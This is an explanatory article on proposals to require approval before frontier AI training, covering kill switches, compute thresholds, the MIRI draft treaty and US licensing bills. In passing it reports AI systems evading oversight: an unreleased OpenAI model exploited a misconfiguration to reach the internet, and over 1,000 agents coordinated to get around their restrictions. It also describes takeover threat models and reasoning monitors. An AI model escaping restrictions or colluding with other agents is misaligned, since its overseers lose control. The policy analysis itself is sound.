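# Should frontier AI training be blocked worldwide unless it is approved?

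## What "kill switch on by default" means for AI training

A default-on kill switch for AI training is a proposed rule that would bar anyone in the world from starting a frontier training run until a public authority has approved it. A training run is the computation that turns data into a working AI model, and a frontier run produces a model at or near the highest capability so far. Supporters fear that a capable enough model could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping human control, and they think the safest time to prevent this is before the model exists. The main objection is that nobody can know how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, so an approver would have no basis for a decision.

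In 2023 OpenAI argued publicly for licensing powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Licensing then lost political support, but the idea returned in 2026 in a stricter form.

### Two things with one name

Most people who talk about an AI kill switch mean an emergency stop, which is the authority and technical means to halt an AI system or a computing site once somebody sees a danger. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes several that companies have built. At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads the written reasoning of the company's agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. MuleSoft, a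 Salesforce company, has a product that cuts off the credentials an agent needs, and an operator can use it on one request or on a whole company account. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, uses the term in the same sense, though the German broadcaster DW points out that it would still depend on the cooperation of private companies.

The other meaning is a standing block that an authority lifts case by case. Axios also gives an example of this, a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips that run only while they hold a valid operating licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the engineering designs. In one, each chip has an allowance that runs down as it computes, and the chip stops working unless a freshly signed licence tops it up. In another, a chip with an expired licence slows to 1% of its normal speed. Neither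 design is ready for use against a determined opponent. A standing block does not need special chips, because a law that makes unapproved training a crime is also a standing block on paper.

The phrase "kill switch on by default" is easy to misread, because under a standing block, training is off when the switch is on. Clearer names are "blocked unless approved" for this arrangement and "allowed unless stopped" for one that relies on an emergency stop.

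The two rules differ most when nobody acts, for example because the responsible official is overworked or has missed a warning. If training is allowed unless stopped, the run continues, and the typical failure is a danger that goes unnoticed. If training is blocked unless approved, the run never starts, and the typical failure is a harmless project that waits for months. The same equipment can serve both rules. If a chip's licence expires every month, the authority can end a run by declining to renew it. A standing block on such chips therefore includes a slow emergency stop, though an emergency stop does not include a block.

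### From the first training run to release

A developer begins by acquiring chips, choosing the model's design and preparing a very large dataset. Governments can already put an approval gate (a point that a project may not pass without permission) at this stage. For example, US export controls restrict who abroad may buy advanced AI chips.

The next stage is pre-training, the first large training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, explains that the model builds general knowledge from a broad dataset and stores it in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This usually happens in one place, on a supercomputer. A default-on kill switch would prevent pre-training from starting without approval. Regulators can identify when it starts, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025)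 notes that the European Union's guidelines treat the start of the large pre-training run as the beginning of a model's lifecycle. An authority could also pause the run partway through and let it continue only after tests on the partly trained model.

In post-training, the next stage, the developer trains the model further on examples of particular tasks, uses reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and teaches the model to use tools. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes these steps as using far less computation than pre-training. That description fits the models of 2023 better than later ones, because developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning. Post-training can also add capabilities that the approver of the first run never considered, which is a reason to require separate approval for it. In *Technical Requirements for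 Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference (the running of a finished model) as separate capacities. They point out that if a dangerous model already exists, controls on training do little and governments have to restrict inference instead.

Developers test a model during and after these stages with capability evaluations, which measure what it can do, including dangerous things like finding flaws in software. The developer's own staff often use the model before the public does, including to help build its successor. Some proposals would set conditions on that use. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) discusses two of them. One would make laboratories evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next, and the other would require three to nine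 months of public use first. Lorica doubts the second, since public use may not reveal the risks of giving a model access to a laboratory's research tools. In September 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. An approval requirement that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent that incident.

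Release is the last gate, and governments have been most active there. The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

### Measuring a run before it starts

A rule that covers only the largest training runs needs a way to identify them, and most proposals use the amount of computation. They set a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The similar term FLOP/s means operations per second and measures the speed of the hardware rather than the total computation in a run.

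The size of a run follows from four numbers:

operations = chips × speed of each chip × share of time in use × seconds

Take a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of a single NVIDIA H100 chip, about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, a common number format in AI training. Chips lose much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they do useful work 40% of the time. The cluster then performs

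10,000 × (990 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 29 days, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 290 days. A developer with 100,000 such chips could do the larger run in about 29 days.

These figures correspond to legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the figure to 10²⁶. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required reports on computing clusters with fast internal networks and a speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that speed is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s and, at 40% use, would pass the EU's threshold in about three days.

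This measure is convenient for a scheme of prior approval because a developer knows all four numbers in advance. Large runs take considerable planning, including the allocation of chips up front, as the trade news site PPC Land reports from the EU guidelines, so an applicant could state the size of a run before it began. The count depends on which computation is included. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, while the AI Act adds fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data, so the same model can be above or below a threshold depending on the method used. Size is also only a rough measure of danger, which is why *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends thresholds as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

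### From notice to prohibition

Once a rule has picked out its runs, it can treat them with more or less severity. Four grades cover most proposals.

| Rule | If the authority does nothing | Who bears the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to government | Training goes ahead | The government, which needs some other legal ground to intervene |
| Notice plus a power to object | Training goes ahead after a waiting period | The authority, which must show why the run should not proceed |
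| Approval | Training does not start | The developer, who must show that the run meets the authority's standard |
| Prohibition | Training does not start | The developer, who can meet it only by getting the law changed |

American drug law contains both middle grades. A company that wants to begin human trials of a new drug files its plans with the Food and Drug Administration and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it must prove to the agency that the drug is safe and effective.

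The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. Suppose the main objection to the proposal is right, and nobody can tell before training how dangerous a model will be. If the authority could only object to runs, it could never show that one was too dangerous, and every run would go ahead. If developers needed approval, they could never show that a run was safe enough, and none would start unless the authority accepted something easier to prove, such as good security at the site. Two people can therefore agree on how well danger can be forecast and still want opposite rules, because they disagree about whether training should go ahead when the danger is unknown.

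A bill can also combine grades. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have put before the US Congress, would prohibit outright any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. According to Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, less capable but still "advanced" systems would be paused until a new federal regulator has rules and review processes in place. Approval would then replace the pause. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a permit system under a Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose secretary would decide what counts as advanced.

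How restrictive a rule is depends on more than its grade. An approval requirement is close to a register if the authority approves every complete application within a week. A two-year waiting period can bring a rule close to a ban even when the authority only has the power to object.

### Whether any government requires approval now

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom requires a developer to get approval before training a frontier model. Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the criteria for a high-impact model. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interprets this as requiring notice before training if the developer can foresee that the model will meet the criteria. The developer may dispute the classification, but does not have to delay training while waiting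 for an answer. In the United States, the June executive order says its section on frontier models must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of their development or release. State laws in California, New York and Illinois rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California passed its law only after dropping the duties that an earlier bill would have imposed before training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari calls the licensing of training runs the enforcement mechanism "most directly embedded in existing law", but the European and American examples offered are duties and reports, and none requires a developer to wait for permission. The closest thing to a licence in practice applies to release. The Center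 for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the federal government has assumed this power without a statute: in June 2026 it used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, and OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a preview at the government's request until the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

### The four positions

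Supporters of a worldwide block would make every frontier training run illegal, and if possible technically impossible, until an authority approves it. Supporters of an emergency stop would allow training but have governments and developers prepare the means to halt it if a danger appears. Others would leave training alone and test finished models at release. Senator Josh Hawley's bill for mandatory federal testing of the most powerful models, summarised in LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, leans towards this approach. The least restrictive position would regulate only what people do with AI. Lorica, whose default is to apply existing laws to AI applications industry by industry, comes close to this position.

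## The case for blocking training worldwide unless it is approved

The most detailed case for a standing block comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. MIRI expects human extinction if developers use present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty and an argument for it. Other supporters have added reasons for acting before training, for acting everywhere at once, and for requiring developers to ask permission.

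### Harms that cannot be undone

Scher and colleagues think humanity could recover from most of the damage AI might do, including economic upheaval, wars, cyberattacks, biological weapons and police states. They write that humanity "can probably survive them". Their exception is an AI that permanently takes power from humans, perhaps to stop them from building a rival or because its goals don't include human survival.

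Governments usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. After a plane crash, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. That method fails if nobody survives the first accident, so the MIRI team wants a stricter standard than nuclear treaties have met. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. The team argues that a similar breakout with superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

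Supporters also think the chance of disaster is high. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. Supporters point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

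The argument does not need numbers that large. Let *p* be the amount by which a block lowers the chance of extinction, *L* the number of lives at stake and *D* the cost of delay, also in lives. Blocking is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *D*.

About 8 billion people are alive, so by this reckoning, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives, and lowering it by one percentage point is worth 80 million.

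Surveys do not measure *p*, however, because respondents give opinions about the whole future of AI, while an approver decides on one run at a time, and a block might only postpone the disaster. *D* can also be large and irreversible. If a later model would have helped to cure a disease, people will die during the delay whom the cure would have saved. The irreversibility argument is therefore strong only for runs that might lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues respond that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so the limits should be low.

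### Why the block comes before training

A developer could instead train a model, test it, and delete it if it proved dangerous. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, calls this "a dangerous road" in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He expects a company that has spent heavily on a model to feel enormous pressure to use it, and other people to be tempted to leak or steal it.

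A finished model is a file of weights. Anyone who obtains the file can copy it and remove its safeguards with some further training, and no regulator can recall the copies. Meta released its Llama 3.1 405B model with safeguards, but Aguirre notes that a version without any had already leaked.

Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to restrict inference, and Scher and colleagues warn that this takes more intrusive controls. If the model could do AI research, it might find more efficient training methods, which would make limits on hardware less effective.

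*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. It recommends limiting computation instead, which a regulator can measure before the model exists. Its proposed "Compute Pause Button" would combine legal limits with chip tracking and hardware that stops working at a set amount of computation.

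A model might also do harm while it is still in training. The *Compute Governance* page of the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, lists a proposal by David A. Dalrymple for rules against a "lab leak" during training runs. The term comes from biology, where it refers to a pathogen escaping from a laboratory. OpenAI's network incident of September 2026 was a mild example in AI.

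Dalrymple proposes two thresholds for the size of a training run. Above the "Frontier" threshold, state or international inspectors would test the model at several points during training and could pause the run if it was becoming too dangerous for the precautions in place, though the developer could appeal. Above the higher "Horizon" threshold, runs would be forbidden by default, unless the safety measures convinced a supermajority of an expert board and all the participating countries' representatives also agreed. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in capability, and the board could lower them quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient. Developers could test smaller models after training, but before the outputs reached people or vulnerable computer systems.

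These arguments are strong objections to checks that begin only at release. They are weaker objections to an emergency stop, because halting a run partway also prevents a finished model, and Dalrymple relies on that power between the two thresholds. To justify also blocking training at the start, supporters must believe that inspectors might miss the warning signs or that a developer might carry on anyway.

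### Why no developer stops alone

Many people who build frontier AI say they are worried about it but keep building it. Scher and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem in which each developer expects a less careful one to take the lead if it stops. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

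Aguirre sees four ways for such a race to end: the racers stop by agreement or under outside force, one of them wins and stops the others, they destroy one another's ability to continue, or several reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre doubts that anyone can win safely, because the winner would have to prevent every rival from catching up, and nuclear-armed rivals that saw this coming would have strong reasons to sabotage or attack the project. If several finish together, control is less likely because each has had to hurry, so the remaining option is an agreement to stop.

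Whether an agreement could hold depends on what each side wants most. If each side most wants to continue alone while the other stops, both will be tempted to cheat, and only heavy penalties can prevent cheating. If each side most wants both to stop, it mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. Aguirre thinks governments would come to prefer that both stop once they saw that nobody could win, as the United States and the Soviet Union did about nuclear war late in the Cold War.

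Some company leaders already say they would support slowing down if others did too. Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres, reports in its findings that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would support a pause if other companies and countries also paused. It quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. Such promises are easy to make while the condition is far from being met, but they suggest that companies would resist a credible international agreement less than a rule for one country.

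The race is a reason for an international rule, but not necessarily for a block on training, since governments could instead agree to build emergency stops and use them together.

### Who should have to prove what

An approval rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which its supporters think is fair. The developer hopes to profit from the model, while the risk falls on billions of people who have not agreed to it. Aguirre observes that companies have no natural market incentive to prevent many of the harms that fall on others. The developer also knows its own system best, so it is in the best position to produce evidence.

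The best-known public demand of this kind is a statement from October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the text, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. More than 1,000 experts and public figures signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon as signatories.

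An open letter in March 2023 called for a weaker measure, a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Training would resume after the pause unless someone could justify extending it. The 2025 statement sets no end date, so anyone who wants to build superintelligence would have to meet its conditions first.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the organisers' own polling in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*: 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. This is evidence of public unease about superintelligence, but weaker evidence of support for a worldwide approval system. The statement sets no compute threshold, names no authority and has no rule about ordinary frontier models, so someone could sign it and still oppose training licences.

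Scher and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to meet the burden of proof. They think nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a very advanced AI share human values, so they do not trust a licensing body to approve one. Their draft bans the largest training runs and allows case-by-case approval only for smaller ones.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft starts with the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, and other countries would join later. The two would form an Executive Council that could make new decisions only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would run the scheme from day to day, and each council member could veto its decisions. The council could admit more members, and each would gain a veto.

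The treatment of a training run depends on its size:

- **Below 10²² FLOP:** developers need no approval and face no monitoring.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer's government must report the run in advance, and the run needs approval. It may use only methods on an official list, the AI Technique Whitelist.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** the draft prohibits the run.
- **Post-training above 10²³ FLOP:** the draft prohibits this too. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so a company could not keep enlarging an old model.

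These limits are low. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents working at 40% of full speed would reach 10²² FLOP in about 40 minutes and 10²⁴ in about three days. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the ban's threshold. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each.

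The draft also requires governments to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed in a lower-precision number format would need about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore complete a reportable run but would struggle to complete a prohibited one.

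For runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft is closer to a ban than to a system in which officials approve each good application. Such runs could go ahead only through an exemption, a higher threshold or an end to the restrictions. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once researchers have spent several years successfully solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) and agree on which methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

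#### How approval works under Article IV

Suppose a Chinese company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a run of about a day and a half on the same 10,000-chip cluster. The Chinese government must report the plan to the Technical Body before training starts. The report must contain all the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and the Technical Body's staff get supervised access to the data.

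American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the run in writing. The run cannot start if either side refuses, or until both have answered, because Article IV sets no deadline. Once training begins, the Technical Body may monitor it, order a pause, and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model.

The paper's main text broadly matches this but differs on details that would matter in practice. It describes approval by "coalition authorities", which sounds like a single office, whereas Article IV gives each of two rival states a veto. It describes monitoring of these runs as required, but under the article the Technical Body "may" monitor them. It also describes runs above 10²⁴ FLOP as prohibited, although the article lets the Technical Body authorise exceptions. MIRI's later summary correctly describes the double approval and mentions exceptions for specialised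 training, such as narrow medical systems, but it too describes monitoring as if it always happened.

An earlier version was more generous to applicants. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, approval was automatic if the international agency didn't respond within 30 days. The agency could extend the period repeatedly, with notice each time, and governments could appeal against excessive delays. A council of 15 countries made most decisions by majority. That version gave the agency a power to object, much like the American rule for starting drug trials. The November version requires the agency's approval, so a run can't go ahead if the agency doesn't respond.

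The change probably makes the agreement easier for the United States and China to accept, because neither has to trust an international majority. It also lets each delay the other's commercial projects for reasons unrelated to safety. A dispute would go to the Executive Council, where the same two governments must both agree.

Before training starts, the draft lets inspectors confirm the planned size of the run, read the code and check whether the methods are on the list, even though they cannot know how capable the model will be. An unfamiliar method would also be a sign that somebody had been doing forbidden research. These checks do not measure danger directly. The approach assumes that a fairly small run with known methods is safe enough, and it prohibits anything larger.

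#### The presumption against unauthorised training

Under Article II, governments must assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits aims at superintelligence, so they do not have to prove the developer's intent. Proving it would be hard from outside a secret project.

The presumption matters because Article XII allows members to respond to credible evidence of such an attempt with sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks. A company that miscounted its computation could therefore look like a threat to humanity. To reduce that risk, the draft includes a dispute procedure that gives a government five days to answer an inquiry, and it forbids force except in an emergency or after other means have failed.

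### Aguirre's gate and the other proposals

Aguirre would set much higher limits and introduce them in stages. The US government would first ask companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. It would encourage other countries to do the same, and could lift its own pause if they refused. Within about a year, companies would have to register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and large clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to continue computing. An international agency would later take over the limits. It could lower them as training methods improved, or raise them if developers could offer something close to provable safety.

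Below that ceiling, the rules would depend on what the AI can do. A system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan before training, while a system with only two of those properties would need registration. An official can examine a plan in advance, but deciding which systems need one is harder because a developer has to predict the model's abilities before it exists.

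*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set thresholds. One of the four, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), also includes licences for developers.

| Proposal | Bans training above | Requires licensing, registration or monitoring above | Limits on hardware speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
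| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (registration) | Ban on running an AI above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; permission for clusters above 10¹⁸ |

Two of Koopmanschap and Barten's entries are open to dispute. They list 10²⁵ FLOP as a ban for Al Ramiah and colleagues, whose paper gives that figure as an example of a ceiling above which developers face "higher scrutiny". They also classify Aguirre's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as licensing, though Aguirre's own example requires only registration at that size.

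The bans' compute limits differ by a factor of 1,000. This is partly because Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before AI can automate it, while Aguirre's limit is meant mainly to prevent superintelligence and leaves lesser systems to other rules. *Taking control* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, with an exception for a secure multinational consortium. Scher and colleagues kept that number two years later, although models trained with that much compute had become more capable by then.

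A fixed limit on training computation would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. If that continued, a capability that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. They conclude that a limit on computation cannot last by itself, so their agreement would also restrict research into more efficient training, better AI chips and other methods that could lead towards superintelligence.

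Developers might also try to divide the work between models. Aguirre and Dalrymple would both count the computation used to train any earlier model that produced training data for the new one. A company that used a large model to teach a small one would have to add together the computation used to train each.

### The costs its authors accept

Scher and colleagues consider the race to superintelligence worse than the drawbacks of their agreement. They acknowledge that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, open some routes to authoritarian rule, give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

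They respond to the objection about lost benefits by saying that people could keep using existing models and that developers could still build specialised systems, such as self-driving cars. This would preserve much of what AI does already, but it would not replace the discoveries that larger general models might make over a halt of several decades. They do not estimate the value of those discoveries.

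They consider whether a shorter halt would be enough if AI systems sped up the safety research. They think such a plan might succeed with far more caution than developers now show, but they would not stake everything on it. They worry that an early system might not be able to solve the problem, while a more capable one would be more dangerous to build and use. People would also have to trust the system's work, or find a way to get useful work out of a system they did not trust.

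The risk of leaking information is easier to contain. Inspectors would see training code and data that companies regard as trade secrets, and some of them would work for a rival government. The draft restricts access to the data, requires that access to be logged, and allows in-person review at the training site. These measures make copying harder, but inspectors could still remember useful techniques.

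Of the proposal's drawbacks, the authors address the risk of authoritarian abuse most directly. They concede that a government could misuse central control of chips, monitoring of training runs and lists of AI researchers, and they propose narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their main reply compares this risk with what they expect to happen without an agreement, which is that a private company builds superintelligence with little public oversight, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. That comparison is persuasive for readers who expect superintelligence soon. If it is decades away, or if present methods cannot produce it, the world would accept the surveillance without preventing any such concentration of power.

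## Training licences in national bills and policy plans

An international agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted would depend on national governments to license and police companies in their own territory. American politicians began discussing such licences more than two years before the draft appeared.

### The licensing debate of 2023

At a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested licensing and testing requirements for the development and release of powerful AI models. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. He did not explain how the agency would measure a model's capabilities before it was trained. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified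 at the same hearing, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) made the fuller case two months later. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of models in use, and that capabilities spread quickly after release. It recommended that governments set safety standards and require developers to register and report. Its strongest proposed tool for enforcing the standards was a licence to deploy a frontier model, and possibly one to develop it. The paper warned that licensing might be too heavy a burden for the models of 2023 and could protect large companies from competition, but its authors expected licensing to become reasonable if models began to threaten public safety on a large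 scale.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Licensed companies would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report incidents. A company could meet these conditions without asking permission for individual training runs.

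Critics thought licensing would do more harm than it prevented. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that controls on development would leave the most powerful models in a few hands. He wanted governments to regulate how people use models instead. Congress did not adopt the framework. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked developers only to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. By May 2025 Altman had changed position and told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

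### From a slogan to permits

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote the first detailed American bill to require permits before training. It published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024 as a model for Congress. A new agency, the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, would have sorted AI systems by how much concern they raised, and developers of the more worrying ones would have needed a permit to train them.

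The group admitted that its bill covered many systems that would turn out to be harmless, but said this was hard to avoid because nobody can reliably predict what a general-purpose model will be able to do. To limit the burden, the bill included a fast track that let developers of tools with a clearly limited purpose, such as self-driving cars, fraud detection and weather forecasting, claim an exemption on a short form.

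Officials cannot tell in advance whether a general model will help someone design a weapon, so the fast track relies on something they can usually tell, such as whether a company is building a weather model. As a result, every developer of a large general model must go through the full procedure, however safe the model turns out to be. The bill never reached a vote, and the Center for AI Policy closed in 2025.

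ControlAI, the campaign group behind *A Narrow Path*, proposed three licences that would apply at different stages:

- **A training licence** for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Before starting, the developer would describe the planned run, predict the model's capabilities, and explain how it would keep the model safe and shut it down if necessary.
- **A compute licence** for operators of data centres faster than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
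- **An application licence** for developers who want to build a major new capability onto a model that already has a training licence.

The compute licence would cover sites with as few as about 100 H100s, which together can perform 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At 40% use, such a site would need nearly eight years to perform 10²⁵ operations, too long for it to be a practical way to complete a run that needs a training licence. But it could contribute to a run that a developer had spread across many sites. Of the three licences, the training licence is the most open to the main objection to prior approval, because part of the evidence is the developer's own prediction of what the model will do.

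In a paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield (2025) suggests a similar combination for national regulators. Developers would submit risk assessments and obtain pre-approvals for runs above a compute threshold, data centres would report how customers used their machines, and models would undergo a further check before release. The usage reports would make the pre-approvals more credible, because a regulator could compare the run a company described with the computation it bought. An international agency would monitor the national systems and align their rules.

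### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most restrictive bill before Congress grew out of promises that companies had made. In August 2026, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026), Sen. Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development and reminded them of their companies' statements about stopping if their systems became too risky to control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, quotes Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards. Under such promises, each company judges its own systems and keeps training until it decides to stop, whereas the bill would begin by stopping every company.

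The sponsors also point to an incident at OpenAI that became public in July. More than 1,000 of the company's AI agents found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get around their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The delay supports the sponsors' preference for a block, since an emergency stop can be used only after someone has noticed the problem.

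Sanders and Casar announced the bill on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Its two main parts are a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on "advanced" AI.

#### What counts as advanced

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's section-by-section summary defines an advanced system as one trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. This definition is firmer than the arrangement Wilkins described, in which the secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which systems were advanced. The EU's AI Act uses the same figure but imposes extra duties on European developers that cross it, whereas the bill would require American developers to stop.

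The bill's definition of superintelligence narrowed between its announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, including systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes the introduced text as covering a system that outperforms humans in most domains or tasks. A model that equalled a good professional in many subjects but surpassed people in only a few would fit only the earlier definition. The bill also bans any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general ability.

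#### Whether the department would approve each run

The pause would begin when the bill became law and end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. During the pause, the bill would be stricter than a licensing system, because a developer could not start a covered run even with excellent evidence that it was safe.

After the pause, a company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Cappelletti's Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also says approval would come before deployment.

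On these accounts, the department would approve the company at the start and the finished system at the end. In between, the company would have to submit its plans but not necessarily wait for them to be accepted, so the bill would not clearly require a separate approval for every training run. The department could add that requirement through its own rules, since the sponsors want it to create "model review processes" for development as well as deployment. An expert advisory board would help the department, but the department would have to decide what evidence was good enough.

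#### The ban on warning signs

The bill separately bans systems with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a ban that could matter more to the leading companies than the charter does. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

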